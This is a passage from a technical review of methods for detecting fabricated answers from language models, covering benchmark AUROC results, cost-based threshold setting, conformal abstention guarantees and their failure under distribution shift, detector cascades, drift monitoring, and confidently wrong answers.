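Perplexity is excellent at detecting fabrication on trivia and good on tool calls, but weak on programs and common misconceptions. It doesn't necessarily work better with a larger model. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.3 70B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.79 and SelfCheckGPT had 0.72, both well below their results for the 8B model. P(True) hardly changed, at 0.86.

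The next table shows averages over all 17 datasets. It includes two detectors, SAPLMA and MIND, that use a small neural network trained on the model's hidden states, using answers labelled right or wrong.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
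| SelfCheckGPT | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (trained) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly, possibly in part because of how Li and colleagues computed it. They weighted each sample by its sequence likelihood, apparently without adjusting for length. If two long answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the entropy is close to zero even if the answers disagree. That would explain why the method is close to chance on maths and summaries. On TriviaQA with the same Llama model, Janiak and colleagues measured 0.83 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.71 here. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the method itself, but they show how much the implementation can lower its performance.

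Li and colleagues also chose the direction of each score using the test answers. If a detector gave correct answers the higher scores, they reversed the scores, so no AUROC in the benchmark falls below 0.5. An operator can't reverse a score after the fact, so the figures near 0.5 are optimistic.

Some of the test sets are also small. With Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% confidence interval for perplexity's detection score was 0.81 to 0.85 on 1,964 TriviaQA answers, but 0.30 to 0.77 on 33 HumanEval programs.

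The detectors differ far more in running time than in accuracy. Li and colleagues timed them on batches of up to 100 questions with Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds per batch, P(True) took 174, and length-normalised entropy, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT each took about 440 because they sample five extra answers. P(True) was slow because this version let the model write an assessment, averaging 68 tokens, before its verdict. Reading the probability of "true" directly, as Kadavath and colleagues did, avoids most of that time. The sampling methods took about a hundred times as long as perplexity, yet SelfCheckGPT had a lower average AUROC than perplexity on both Qwen models.

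### A second benchmark

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions in each of three domains, giving only 600 answers. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.69, followed by agreement among five samples, with 0.64. Semantic entropy and two other methods tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones.

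Results from both benchmarks show that self-evaluation is a strong choice among methods that need no training, and that semantic entropy can fail badly outside the conditions OATML tested it under. HalluScan's results also show why it matters that Li and colleagues reversed some scores. A detector that ranks answers backwards would look useful in OpenHalDet but would flag the wrong answers in deployment.

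Cherif also found that the share of hallucinated answers varied 37-fold between domains, which makes a pooled AUROC hard to interpret. Suppose 74% of answers are fabricated in one domain and 2% in another, with equally many answers in each. A score that depended only on the domain, and was higher in the first, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.88 but would be no better than guessing within either domain. Reporting AUROC separately for each domain avoids this problem.

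### Classifiers trained on the model's activations

In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA beat perplexity by between 0.05 and 0.11 on average, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was largest on datasets where perplexity did poorly, such as TruthfulQA (0.77 against 0.62), and there was almost no gain on TriviaQA (0.92 against 0.91). But the eight detectors that used hidden states averaged only 0.69 on that model, against 0.68 for the five based on probabilities.

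*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports much larger gaps, with an AUROC of 0.95 for a simple logistic regression on hidden states, 0.66 for P(True) and 0.53 for perplexity. But the test used pairs of true and false answers that the models hadn't written. In a pilot with Qwen2.5 7B, Lee et al. found the direction in the hidden states that best separated the average true answer from the average false one, then used it to score answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. SAPLMA's averages of 0.73 to 0.78 are a more realistic guide to what an operator would get.

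Trained classifiers also need labels. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 60% of each dataset. In the timing runs, this was at most 60 answers, and SAPLMA's average AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the same four datasets at full size. The test sets in those runs were tiny, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But Lee and colleagues also found that a full logistic regression became the best choice only with about 500 labelled examples.

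Each new kind of task may require more labels. Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating true from false answers were almost at right angles from one dataset to another, so a classifier trained on trivia may rely on the wrong pattern when applied to a summary. Changing the model causes a similar problem, because different models represent text differently.

In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a trained classifier loses when it is moved to a different model. They collected about 92,000 answers to questions about images from six models. Two AI models labelled every word, and people reviewed the labels where the two disagreed. Trained classifiers mostly reached an F1 score of 56% to 58% on individual words, while token log-probability reached 26%. The researchers then adapted a classifier trained on one model to Qwen3.5 4B, without using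 any hallucination labels from the new model. The adapted classifier scored 48%, against 23% for log-probability, so it kept much of its advantage.

Asking a separate strong model to check the answer did better still. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 66% on the answers from Qwen3.5 4B. Its score may be inflated because it was also one of the two models that had labelled the words. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did none of the labelling, scored 64%. For an operator who can afford a second model, using one to check answers is a serious alternative to training a classifier.

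### Accuracy at a given coverage

AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag most of the correct answers. Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of fabrications at the threshold an operator would use. Suppose monitor A scores half of the fabrications above every correct answer and can't distinguish the other half from correct answers. Monitor B scores half of the correct answers below every fabrication and can't distinguish the other half from fabrications. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the operator allows 5% of correct answers to be flagged, monitor A catches 52.5% of the fabrications and monitor B catches 10%.

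AUROC also doesn't depend on how common fabrications are, although the monitor raises far more false alarms for each fabrication it catches when one answer in a thousand is fabricated than when half are.

A more useful report gives the accuracy of the answers that the monitor lets through. Coverage is the share of all answers that pass, and for each level of coverage

accuracy = correct answers let through ÷ all answers let through

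If 10% of answers are fabricated, the two monitors give these results:

| Coverage | Accuracy with monitor A | Accuracy with monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

Monitors A and B have the same AUROC, but A is clearly better for a chatbot that has to answer nearly everything. B is better for a system that can send half of its questions to a human expert and needs the remaining answers to be right.

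*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studies a model that judges factual answers. It fixes an acceptable error rate and reports coverage, the share of answers the model still judges rather than abstaining. When the model is uncertain, it searches the web before abstaining, which recovers a substantial part of the coverage that abstaining immediately would lose. Coverage at a fixed error rate would also suit a monitor whose flags trigger a search.

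These figures hold only if the test answers contain about the same share of fabrications as real traffic. A test set in which half the questions are impossible to answer is useful for measuring AUROC with few labels, but accuracy at 90% coverage would be far lower on it than in a service whose users mostly ask easy questions. The operator can correct for this by weighting the fabricated and correct test answers to match their real proportions, provided that the fabrications in the test resemble those that users will encounter.

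## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and fabricates 5% of them. At the operator's threshold, the monitor flags 70% of the fabrications and 15% of the sound answers. The table compares this case with the same monitor and threshold on harder questions, where the model fabricates 30% of its answers.

| | 5% fabricated | 30% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 350 | 2,100 |
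| Sound answers flagged | 1,425 | 1,050 |
| Total flags | 1,775 | 3,150 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 67% |
| Fabrications released | 150 | 900 |
| Total answers released | 8,225 | 6,850 |
| Share of released answers that are fabricated | 1.8% | 13% |

In the first case, four out of five flags are false alarms because sound answers outnumber fabrications by 19 to 1. An operator can redo the calculation for any fabrication rate using odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is fabricated by 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or 4.7, and a pass multiplies them by 0.30 ÷ 0.85, or 0.35. At a fabrication rate of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 21, so fewer than one flagged answer in twenty is fabricated.

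The two services need different policies. Deleting every flagged answer in the first service would remove four sound answers for each fabrication. In the second, an unflagged answer still has about a one in eight chance of being made up, so users shouldn't be reassured by the absence of a flag.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is fabricated, M the cost of releasing a fabrication and A the cost of withholding a sound answer. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of p × M, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

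p > A ÷ (A + M)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule to security alerts. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.09, so it makes sense to act on some alerts that are probably false. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example with a loss of 80 for a miss and 20 for a false alarm. At a probability of 0.30, the expected loss is 14 for acting and 24 for not acting.

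Checking the answer is a third option. Suppose M is 10, A is 1, and a check adds a loss of 0.5 and always gives the right verdict. The policy with the lowest expected loss then has two thresholds, releasing answers with p below 0.05, checking those between 0.05 and 0.5, and withholding the rest.

These formulas need calibrated probabilities, which most monitors don't produce. An operator can instead try several thresholds on labelled answers and add up the costs at each one. The next table does this for the service where 5% of answers are fabricated, using invented catch rates for a stricter and a looser threshold. Every flagged answer gets a check, which costs 1 and is always right.

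| Policy | Fabrications caught | Sound answers flagged | Flags | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Flag few answers | 40% | 3% | 485 | 1,985 | 3,485 | 15,485 |
| Original threshold | 70% | 15% | 1,775 | 2,525 | 3,275 | 9,275 |
| Flag many answers | 90% | 45% | 4,725 | 4,975 | 5,225 | 7,225 |
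| Check everything | 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Each of the three thresholds is best at one of the three miss costs. When a miss costs only 5, the original threshold is slightly worse than having no monitor, because the checks cost more than the fabrications they catch would have.

*SIFT* (2026) includes a similar analysis for a monitor that looks for unfaithful reasoning traces, with separate penalties for a miss, a false alarm and human review. It concludes that sending 40–50% of cases to a person is best when the penalty for a miss is high. But it assumes that 40% of the traces are unfaithful, so the 40–50% review rate doesn't carry over to a service where 5% of answers are fabricated.

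The labelled set also has to contain enough fabrications to measure the catch rate precisely. If 5% of answers are fabricated, a set of 500 contains only about 25 fabrications, and a catch rate of 70% measured on those 25 has a standard error of nine percentage points.

### Using a threshold on different questions

Operators often have labelled answers to benchmark questions but not to their own users' questions. Bakman and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another. They used 19 scoring methods with Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o mini, they used only the 16 that don't need the model's internal states.

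They picked a target catch rate, such as 70% of wrong answers, and used 500 labelled questions to find the threshold that met it. They applied that threshold to 1,000 test questions and recorded how far the actual catch rate was from the target. They repeated this for targets from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.1 points and averaged the gaps. The table gives this average gap in percentage points for tests on TriviaQA, with thresholds set on TriviaQA itself, on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and on GSM8K (school maths problems).

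| Method | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Google searches | Llama: maths | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: Google searches | GPT-4o mini: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| MARS | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Eccentricity | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
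| LARS | 3.5 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |

Eccentricity places sampled answers in a space based on their similarities, then measures how far they lie from their centre. LARS is a small network trained to score an answer from its tokens and their probabilities.

With Llama, 17 of the 19 methods had an error below 5 points when the threshold came from TriviaQA. Most errors grew when the threshold came from maths problems instead. P(True) had an error of 25.5 points, which could turn an intended catch rate of 70% into about 45%. In the running example, the monitor would then release about 280 fabrications instead of 150.

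Bakman and colleagues single out MARS, semantic entropy and eccentricity as reliable. Their errors stayed below 10 points in every test, including when thresholds set on trivia were applied to maths. A variant of eccentricity that scores each answer separately also stayed below 10 points. LARS did much worse, although its training data included questions from all three datasets. With GPT-4o mini, its error reached 39.5 points when a trivia threshold was applied to maths.

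A method can have a low error here and still detect fabrication poorly. Random scores would do very well on this test, because a threshold that flags 70% of wrong answers in one dataset would flag about 70% in any other, but it would also flag about 70% of the correct answers. An operator should therefore look for a method with both a stable threshold and a good AUROC.

The Calibrated Entropy Score from Villani and colleagues puts every answer on the same scale, and they say it can be compared across models and tasks without resetting the threshold. But each model and task needs its own reference curve, and the same position on two curves needn't mean the same chance of fabrication. Bakman and colleagues didn't include this score in their tests.

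### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold by a rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use one to decide when a model should reply "I don't know". The operator needs a confidence score, a tolerated error rate α and a calibration set, which here means n questions with labelled answers. The rule is to use the lowest confidence threshold for which

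(wrong answers released + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the calibration set has 99 questions, α is 5%, and the confidence score is the number of samples out of ten that agree with the answer.

| Samples that must agree | Answers released | Wrong answers released | (Wrong + 1) ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 40 | 1 | 2% |
| At least 9 | 55 | 2 | 3% |
| At least 8 | 66 | 4 | 5% |
| At least 7 | 75 | 7 | 8% |

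The rule picks a threshold of eight. If the next user's question comes from the same source as the 99 and is shuffled in with them, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. Even if its answer is wrong, at most five of the 100 answers are both wrong and released at this threshold, so the chance that the new question gets one of them is at most 5%. The "+1" in the formula allows for the new answer being wrong.

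The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so the error rate among released answers can exceed the limit. In the example, 4 of the 66 released answers are wrong, which is 6%. A service that answers only one question in five could meet a 5% limit even if a quarter of its released answers were wrong.

The 5% limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too lenient. To be 95% sure about one particular set, a simple method adds a margin of √(log 20 ÷ 2n) to the measured error rate. The margin is 12 percentage points for 99 questions and 4 for 1,000, so 99 questions are far too few to support a 5% limit this way.

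The guarantee holds even for a useless score, but the model would then have to decline most questions to stay within the limit. A better score lets the service answer more of them. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini Pro judge how well its own samples agreed and used that as the score. Compared with log-probabilities, this score let the model answer more questions on a dataset with long responses and about as many on TriviaQA.

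### Dropping claims from a long answer

Withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful date is wasteful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove individual claims instead. A language model splits each answer into claims and a scoring method rates them. For every answer in the calibration set, the software finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

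(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose nine biographies need thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and the operator wants an 80% chance that everything left in an answer is true. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the system uses the eighth-lowest threshold and drops every claim that scores below 0.80. The threshold a tenth biography needs is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps below, between and above these nine numbers, and in eight of those gaps it is no higher than 0.80.

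Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 inputs from each of three datasets, checking the claims by hand. Their best score for a claim was the number of further samples, out of five, that contained it. On biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to 80%. On Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. With so few inputs, the share had a standard deviation of about 9 points when they repeatedly split the data in half to set and test the threshold.

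Deleting claims can leave a text that no longer makes sense, particularly when one step of reasoning depends on another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling answers that already meet the threshold. This gave more useful output, especially when claims depended heavily on one another.

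The system can also keep a doubtful claim but make it vaguer, as *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) does. In the railway example, ten samples gave 1874, 1847 and 1881. These dates are all in the nineteenth century, so the system could write that the station opened in that century.

### Why the guarantee fails on new questions

Both conformal methods assume that users' questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. If they don't, the monitor can release more fabrications than the limit allows. In the running example, 5% of answers are fabricated and the monitor releases 150 fabrications per 10,000 answers, or 1.5%, which is within a 2% limit. If users start asking harder questions and the fabrication rate rises to 30%, the same threshold releases 900 per 10,000, or 9%.

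In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues tested a method that selects a set of multiple-choice options meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated it on questions from one subject and tested it on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and 16 older open models. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half.

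Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The weights come from a classifier trained on question embeddings to tell the two groups apart. This requires a batch of users' questions but no labelled answers to them. The reweighting brought the results closer to 90%, mostly by making the sets of options larger. The equivalent in the abstention setting would be to decline more questions.

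A threshold can also miss its target when the answers change, even if the questions don't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a claim filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3 4B. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, with the largest drop on maths. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored it, but the stricter threshold left many more answers empty. The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, so a filter can meet its target while giving users nothing. Chen and colleagues scored claims with entailment models and stated confidence, but the guarantee also requires calibration and test data to be alike when the scores come from token probabilities.

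The false alarm rate can also exceed its limit. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a classifier calibrated on one collection of legitimate emails, with a 1% limit on false alarms, had a rate of 2.1% on another collection. With GPT-4o as the classifier, the rate was 0% on the same test but 1.7% when the two collections swapped roles. Claude stayed below 1% both ways, so a change of source doesn't always push the rate over the limit.

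### What to do with a flagged answer

Abstaining is the simplest response to a flag. Liu scored answers to 500 school maths problems by token entropy and kept only the best-scoring half, which raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. This removed about 61 wrong answers but also about 189 right ones, a serious loss if a user can't get the answer elsewhere. In the running example, abstaining on every flag would raise the share of sound answers among those released from 95% to 98.2%, but would withhold 1,425 sound answers.

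Resampling helps when the model is unsure but leans towards the right answer, because the system can draw several answers and give the most common one. It doesn't help with a birthday the model never learned, since every draw is another guess.

Resampling until an answer passes the monitor can do harm. Suppose the model can only fabricate, and each fabrication independently has a 30% chance of passing. After one retry, the chance that a fabrication has reached the user is 51%, and after three retries it is 76%. A system that resamples should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the operator should measure the error rate of the whole procedure.

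Retrieving documents can supply the missing fact. Chen and colleagues found that reference texts consistently improved answers, especially on biographies and Google searches, where the model may not have memorised the facts. Their texts were chosen to contain what the model needed, so a real search engine would help less. Retrieval also suits a monitor with many false alarms, because when the search confirms a flagged answer, the user still gets it, only later.

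A second model can check the flagged answer, with or without documents. If it rejects 80% of fabrications and 10% of sound answers, it would reject 280 fabrications and about 143 sound answers among the 1,775 flagged. The service would withhold far fewer sound answers than if it abstained on every flag, but fabrications would make up 2.3% of released answers instead of 1.8%. A small model can do this check if it has a document to compare the answer with. In Chen and colleagues' tests, entailment models matched or beat language models that stated their confidence, while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

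Human review is the most expensive option. At three minutes per answer, checking 1,775 flags takes 89 hours, and four fifths of that time is spent on sound answers. If 30% of answers are fabricated, review takes about 158 hours, but two thirds of the flags are correct. It makes sense to use an automatic check first to remove the obvious false alarms, and to reserve human review for answers where a mistake would be serious.

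Liu's figures directly measure the gain from abstaining based on a score, but the evidence for retrieval and second models comes mostly from tests that applied them to every answer, not just flagged ones. The questions behind flagged answers are harder than average, so retrieval or a second model could help more or less on them than in those tests.

### Running the cheapest scores first

Computing every score for every answer is wasteful when most answers are sound. A cascade starts with the score that needs the least computation and applies two thresholds to it. It releases answers that look clearly sound, acts on those that look clearly suspect, and passes only the rest to a method that needs more computation.

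Liu's cascade starts with token entropy and can then run other checks, such as how close a question is to familiar ones and whether a source supports the answer. About 57% of questions stopped at the first stage, which cut costs by a similar percentage. The scores were only weakly correlated, so the later stages could add information that token entropy lacked. Liu describes the design as exploratory and didn't compare it directly with methods that combine all the scores at once.

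In the running example, stopping 57% of answers at the first stage would leave 4,300 for sampling, which at ten samples each takes 43,000 extra generations instead of 100,000. Suppose the first stage releases 50 of the 500 fabrications by mistake. No later stage can catch those, so the cascade's catch rate can't exceed 90%. The other 450 make up about 10% of the 4,300 remaining answers, twice the original rate. The operator should therefore choose the second threshold using only answers that reach the second stage.

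Another kind of cascade sends hard questions from a small model to a larger one. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) studies whether the small model's confidence can predict when the larger one would abstain. In an example where the large model abstains on 30% of questions, predicting a fifth of those abstentions in advance cuts the total cost by a modest 6.75% and raises the abstention rate to 31.5%.

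Complex abstention systems can require a lot of computation. The one in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) makes 22 model calls per question. According to the paper, this is worthwhile for medical, legal or financial questions but not for casual conversation. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the system also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

### Watching for drift

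A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong as users' questions change. The first thing to watch is the share of answers flagged. If the monitor catches 70% of fabrications and flags 15% of sound answers, then

fabrication rate = (share flagged − 0.15) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15)

In the running example, 17.75% of answers are flagged, which gives an estimated fabrication rate of 5%. If the flagged share rises to 31.5%, the estimate rises to 30%. But the flagged share would rise by the same amount if the fabrication rate stayed at 5% and the false-alarm rate roughly doubled, perhaps because users had started asking open questions with many good answers. To find out which happened, the operator has to label a fresh sample of flagged and released answers, which can also be used to set a new threshold.

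*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates the accuracy of whole groups of answers. It computes token entropies from the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens and summarises each answer's entropies in a few statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. A small classifier uses these statistics to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, and the average of those probabilities is the group's estimated accuracy.

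They tested this with nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of maths and science questions. When trained on two sets, one of school maths and one of olympiad problems, the classifier estimated accuracy on the other eight with an average error of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave larger errors, of 9 to 19 points, probably because the training data included fewer clear successes and failures.

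How well the classifier ranked individual answers was almost unrelated to how well it estimated a group's accuracy, because errors on individual answers can cancel out in an average. So even if a monitor is too weak to flag single answers, an operator may still be able to use the same log-probabilities to find a topic where the model's accuracy is low.

The results on real chats were mixed. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had GPT-5.4 mini grade responses in 11 categories, then predicted each category's average grade from the entropies. The predictions followed the grades closely for four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and could have been due to chance. The grades measure general quality, not fabrication specifically. Changing the temperature, prompt or answer format can shift the entropies without changing quality,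 so the classifier needs retraining after any such change.

According to Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, the standard way to monitor deployed systems is to have a language model grade logged conversations, with tools such as Langfuse and LangSmith. The cost grows with traffic, so companies usually grade only a small portion of it. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python package from the US healthcare company CVS Health that gives each response a confidence score from 0 to 1. The companion paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), adds a way to tune a combination of scores to a particular use. The package makes a monitor easier to build, but that doesn't show how well the monitor would perform in a live service. The scores also aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities, so anyone who installs the package still has to choose a threshold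 using labelled answers to their own users' questions.

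## Fabrications the model is confident about

Suppose one user asks a model which ocean the Mariana Trench is in, and another asks the same about the Java Trench. The model answers "the Pacific" both times, but the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean. For each question, the model gives "Pacific" a probability of 0.97 and "Indian" 0.03, and ten more samples are all "Pacific".

| Score | Mariana Trench (right) | Java Trench (wrong) |
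|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Samples that disagree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A score computed only from the model's output distribution can't separate a true answer from a false one when the distribution has the same shape for both. Any threshold that flags the wrong answer also flags the right one. A different formula won't help, because every formula gives the same result for the same inputs, and more samples would only measure the 0.97 more precisely.

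Sebastian Farquhar, first author of the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, acknowledged when it came out that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that" (University of Oxford, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*). He added that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

The monitor still has some use despite this argument, because answers that a model repeats with high probability are right more often than others, though some are wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 trivia questions to five chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Among answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95, between 11% and 26% were wrong, depending on the model. When they drew ten more samples for each of these errors, 68% of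 the errors came back identical every time. Post-training contributes to this agreement between samples. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the chat models, much worse than OATML got with older chat models.

Estimates of how often a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample depend on what counts as the same answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B wrote exactly the same text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. That figure excludes cases where the samples gave the same answer in different words. The 39% to 99% that Pawar and colleagues found using embedding similarity probably includes some cases where the answers differed in meaning.

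### Where confident errors come from

A model can learn a false answer from its training text. If 97% of the passages about a trench put it in the wrong ocean, a well-trained base model will give the wrong ocean a probability of about 0.97. This answer gets the same score as a confident fabrication, although it isn't strictly a fabrication.

A false premise in the question can also make a model's samples agree. If a user asks why Einstein refused the Nobel Prize, ten samples may give several reasons, all based on the false claim that he refused it. The monitor may flag the reason, but the refusal will look well supported because it came from the question. To test the premise, the system has to ask separately whether Einstein accepted the prize.

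In Pawar and colleagues' test on long documents, each set of five questions ended with one that the document couldn't answer. In one set, the model is asked whether holders of a company's Common Stock have cumulative voting rights, and then whether holders of its "Dispersed Stock" do. A model could easily repeat its first answer and give it high probability. But the detectors scored all five answers together, and there were only 30 sets, so the results don't show how often the detectors would catch the invented answer.

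Systematic reasoning errors are a third source. If a model always counts a carrot as a fruit, ten differently worded solutions will reach the same wrong total. OATML also mentions models whose training rewarded misleading answers, and those answers could be just as consistent.

Popular misconceptions probably explain only a minority of confident errors on trivia. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Both models learned from large amounts of web text, so a widespread misconception should often appear in both, although the larger model may have learned some of the corrections. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors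 were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people have heard of such subjects, so few can have misconceptions about them.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can get right

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it states correctly at other times. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

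The researchers first identified which questions each model could consistently answer correctly. They gave it each question after three worked examples, took its most likely answer and five samples at temperature 0.5, and counted the fact as known only if all six matched the reference. The base models met this standard on about two thirds of TriviaQA questions and about a third of the Google searches in Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers, so the test gave a clear result for nearly all of them.

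They then asked the models the known questions again after a different introduction, such as an instruction to be truthful or an ordinary request for help. The models got between 4% and 14% wrong. Llama had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

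Six correct answers to one prompt might not be enough to show that a model knows something, so Simhi and colleagues checked by shifting the model's hidden states in the direction from wrong answers towards correct ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions where all six answers had been wrong. The two groups do seem to differ, though the shift did not correct most of the errors on known questions.

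They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a share of 10% to 40% with two other prompts, one written as if by a child with a school project. In the newer results for Mistral, the share varied considerably with the measure, the questions and the version of the model.

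| Measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Google searches | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 18% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18% | 42% | 22% | 27% |
| Semantic entropy | 11% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

Switching from token probability to semantic entropy halves the share of errors that count as certain for the base model on Google searches, but makes almost no difference for the instruction-tuned model. The share also depends on how the threshold for certainty is set. When Simhi and colleagues set it using right and wrong answers in their natural proportions, the threshold was lower and even more errors counted as certain. A fixed threshold would make the two versions of Mistral look very different, because about 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about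 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had one of at least 0.9.

First-token probability is also a crude measure. Gemma once wrote "pentagon" where it had previously written "pentahedron". Both words may well start with the same token, in which case the probability of that token is no evidence about the mistake.

These percentages are shares of a small group of errors. With everyday prompts, the base version of Mistral gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Google searches it could answer. If it was certain of 40% of those wrong answers, it was both certain and wrong on under 4% of the searches it could answer. The same calculation gives about 1% for TriviaQA.

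Right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, so any threshold will count some errors as confident, and the figures alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind. Simhi and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing confident errors under two different prompts, using questions from Google searches. Of the confident errors that appeared under either prompt, 13% to 41% appeared under both, compared with 4% to 14% for randomly chosen errors. Some questions therefore tend to produce confident errors under more than one prompt.

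An operator has a better chance of catching these errors than other confident ones, because the model can produce the right answer. Ten samples from the same prompt may all repeat the mistake, but if the operator words the question in a few different ways, the model may answer some versions correctly, and its answers will then disagree.

### How one fabrication makes the next look certain

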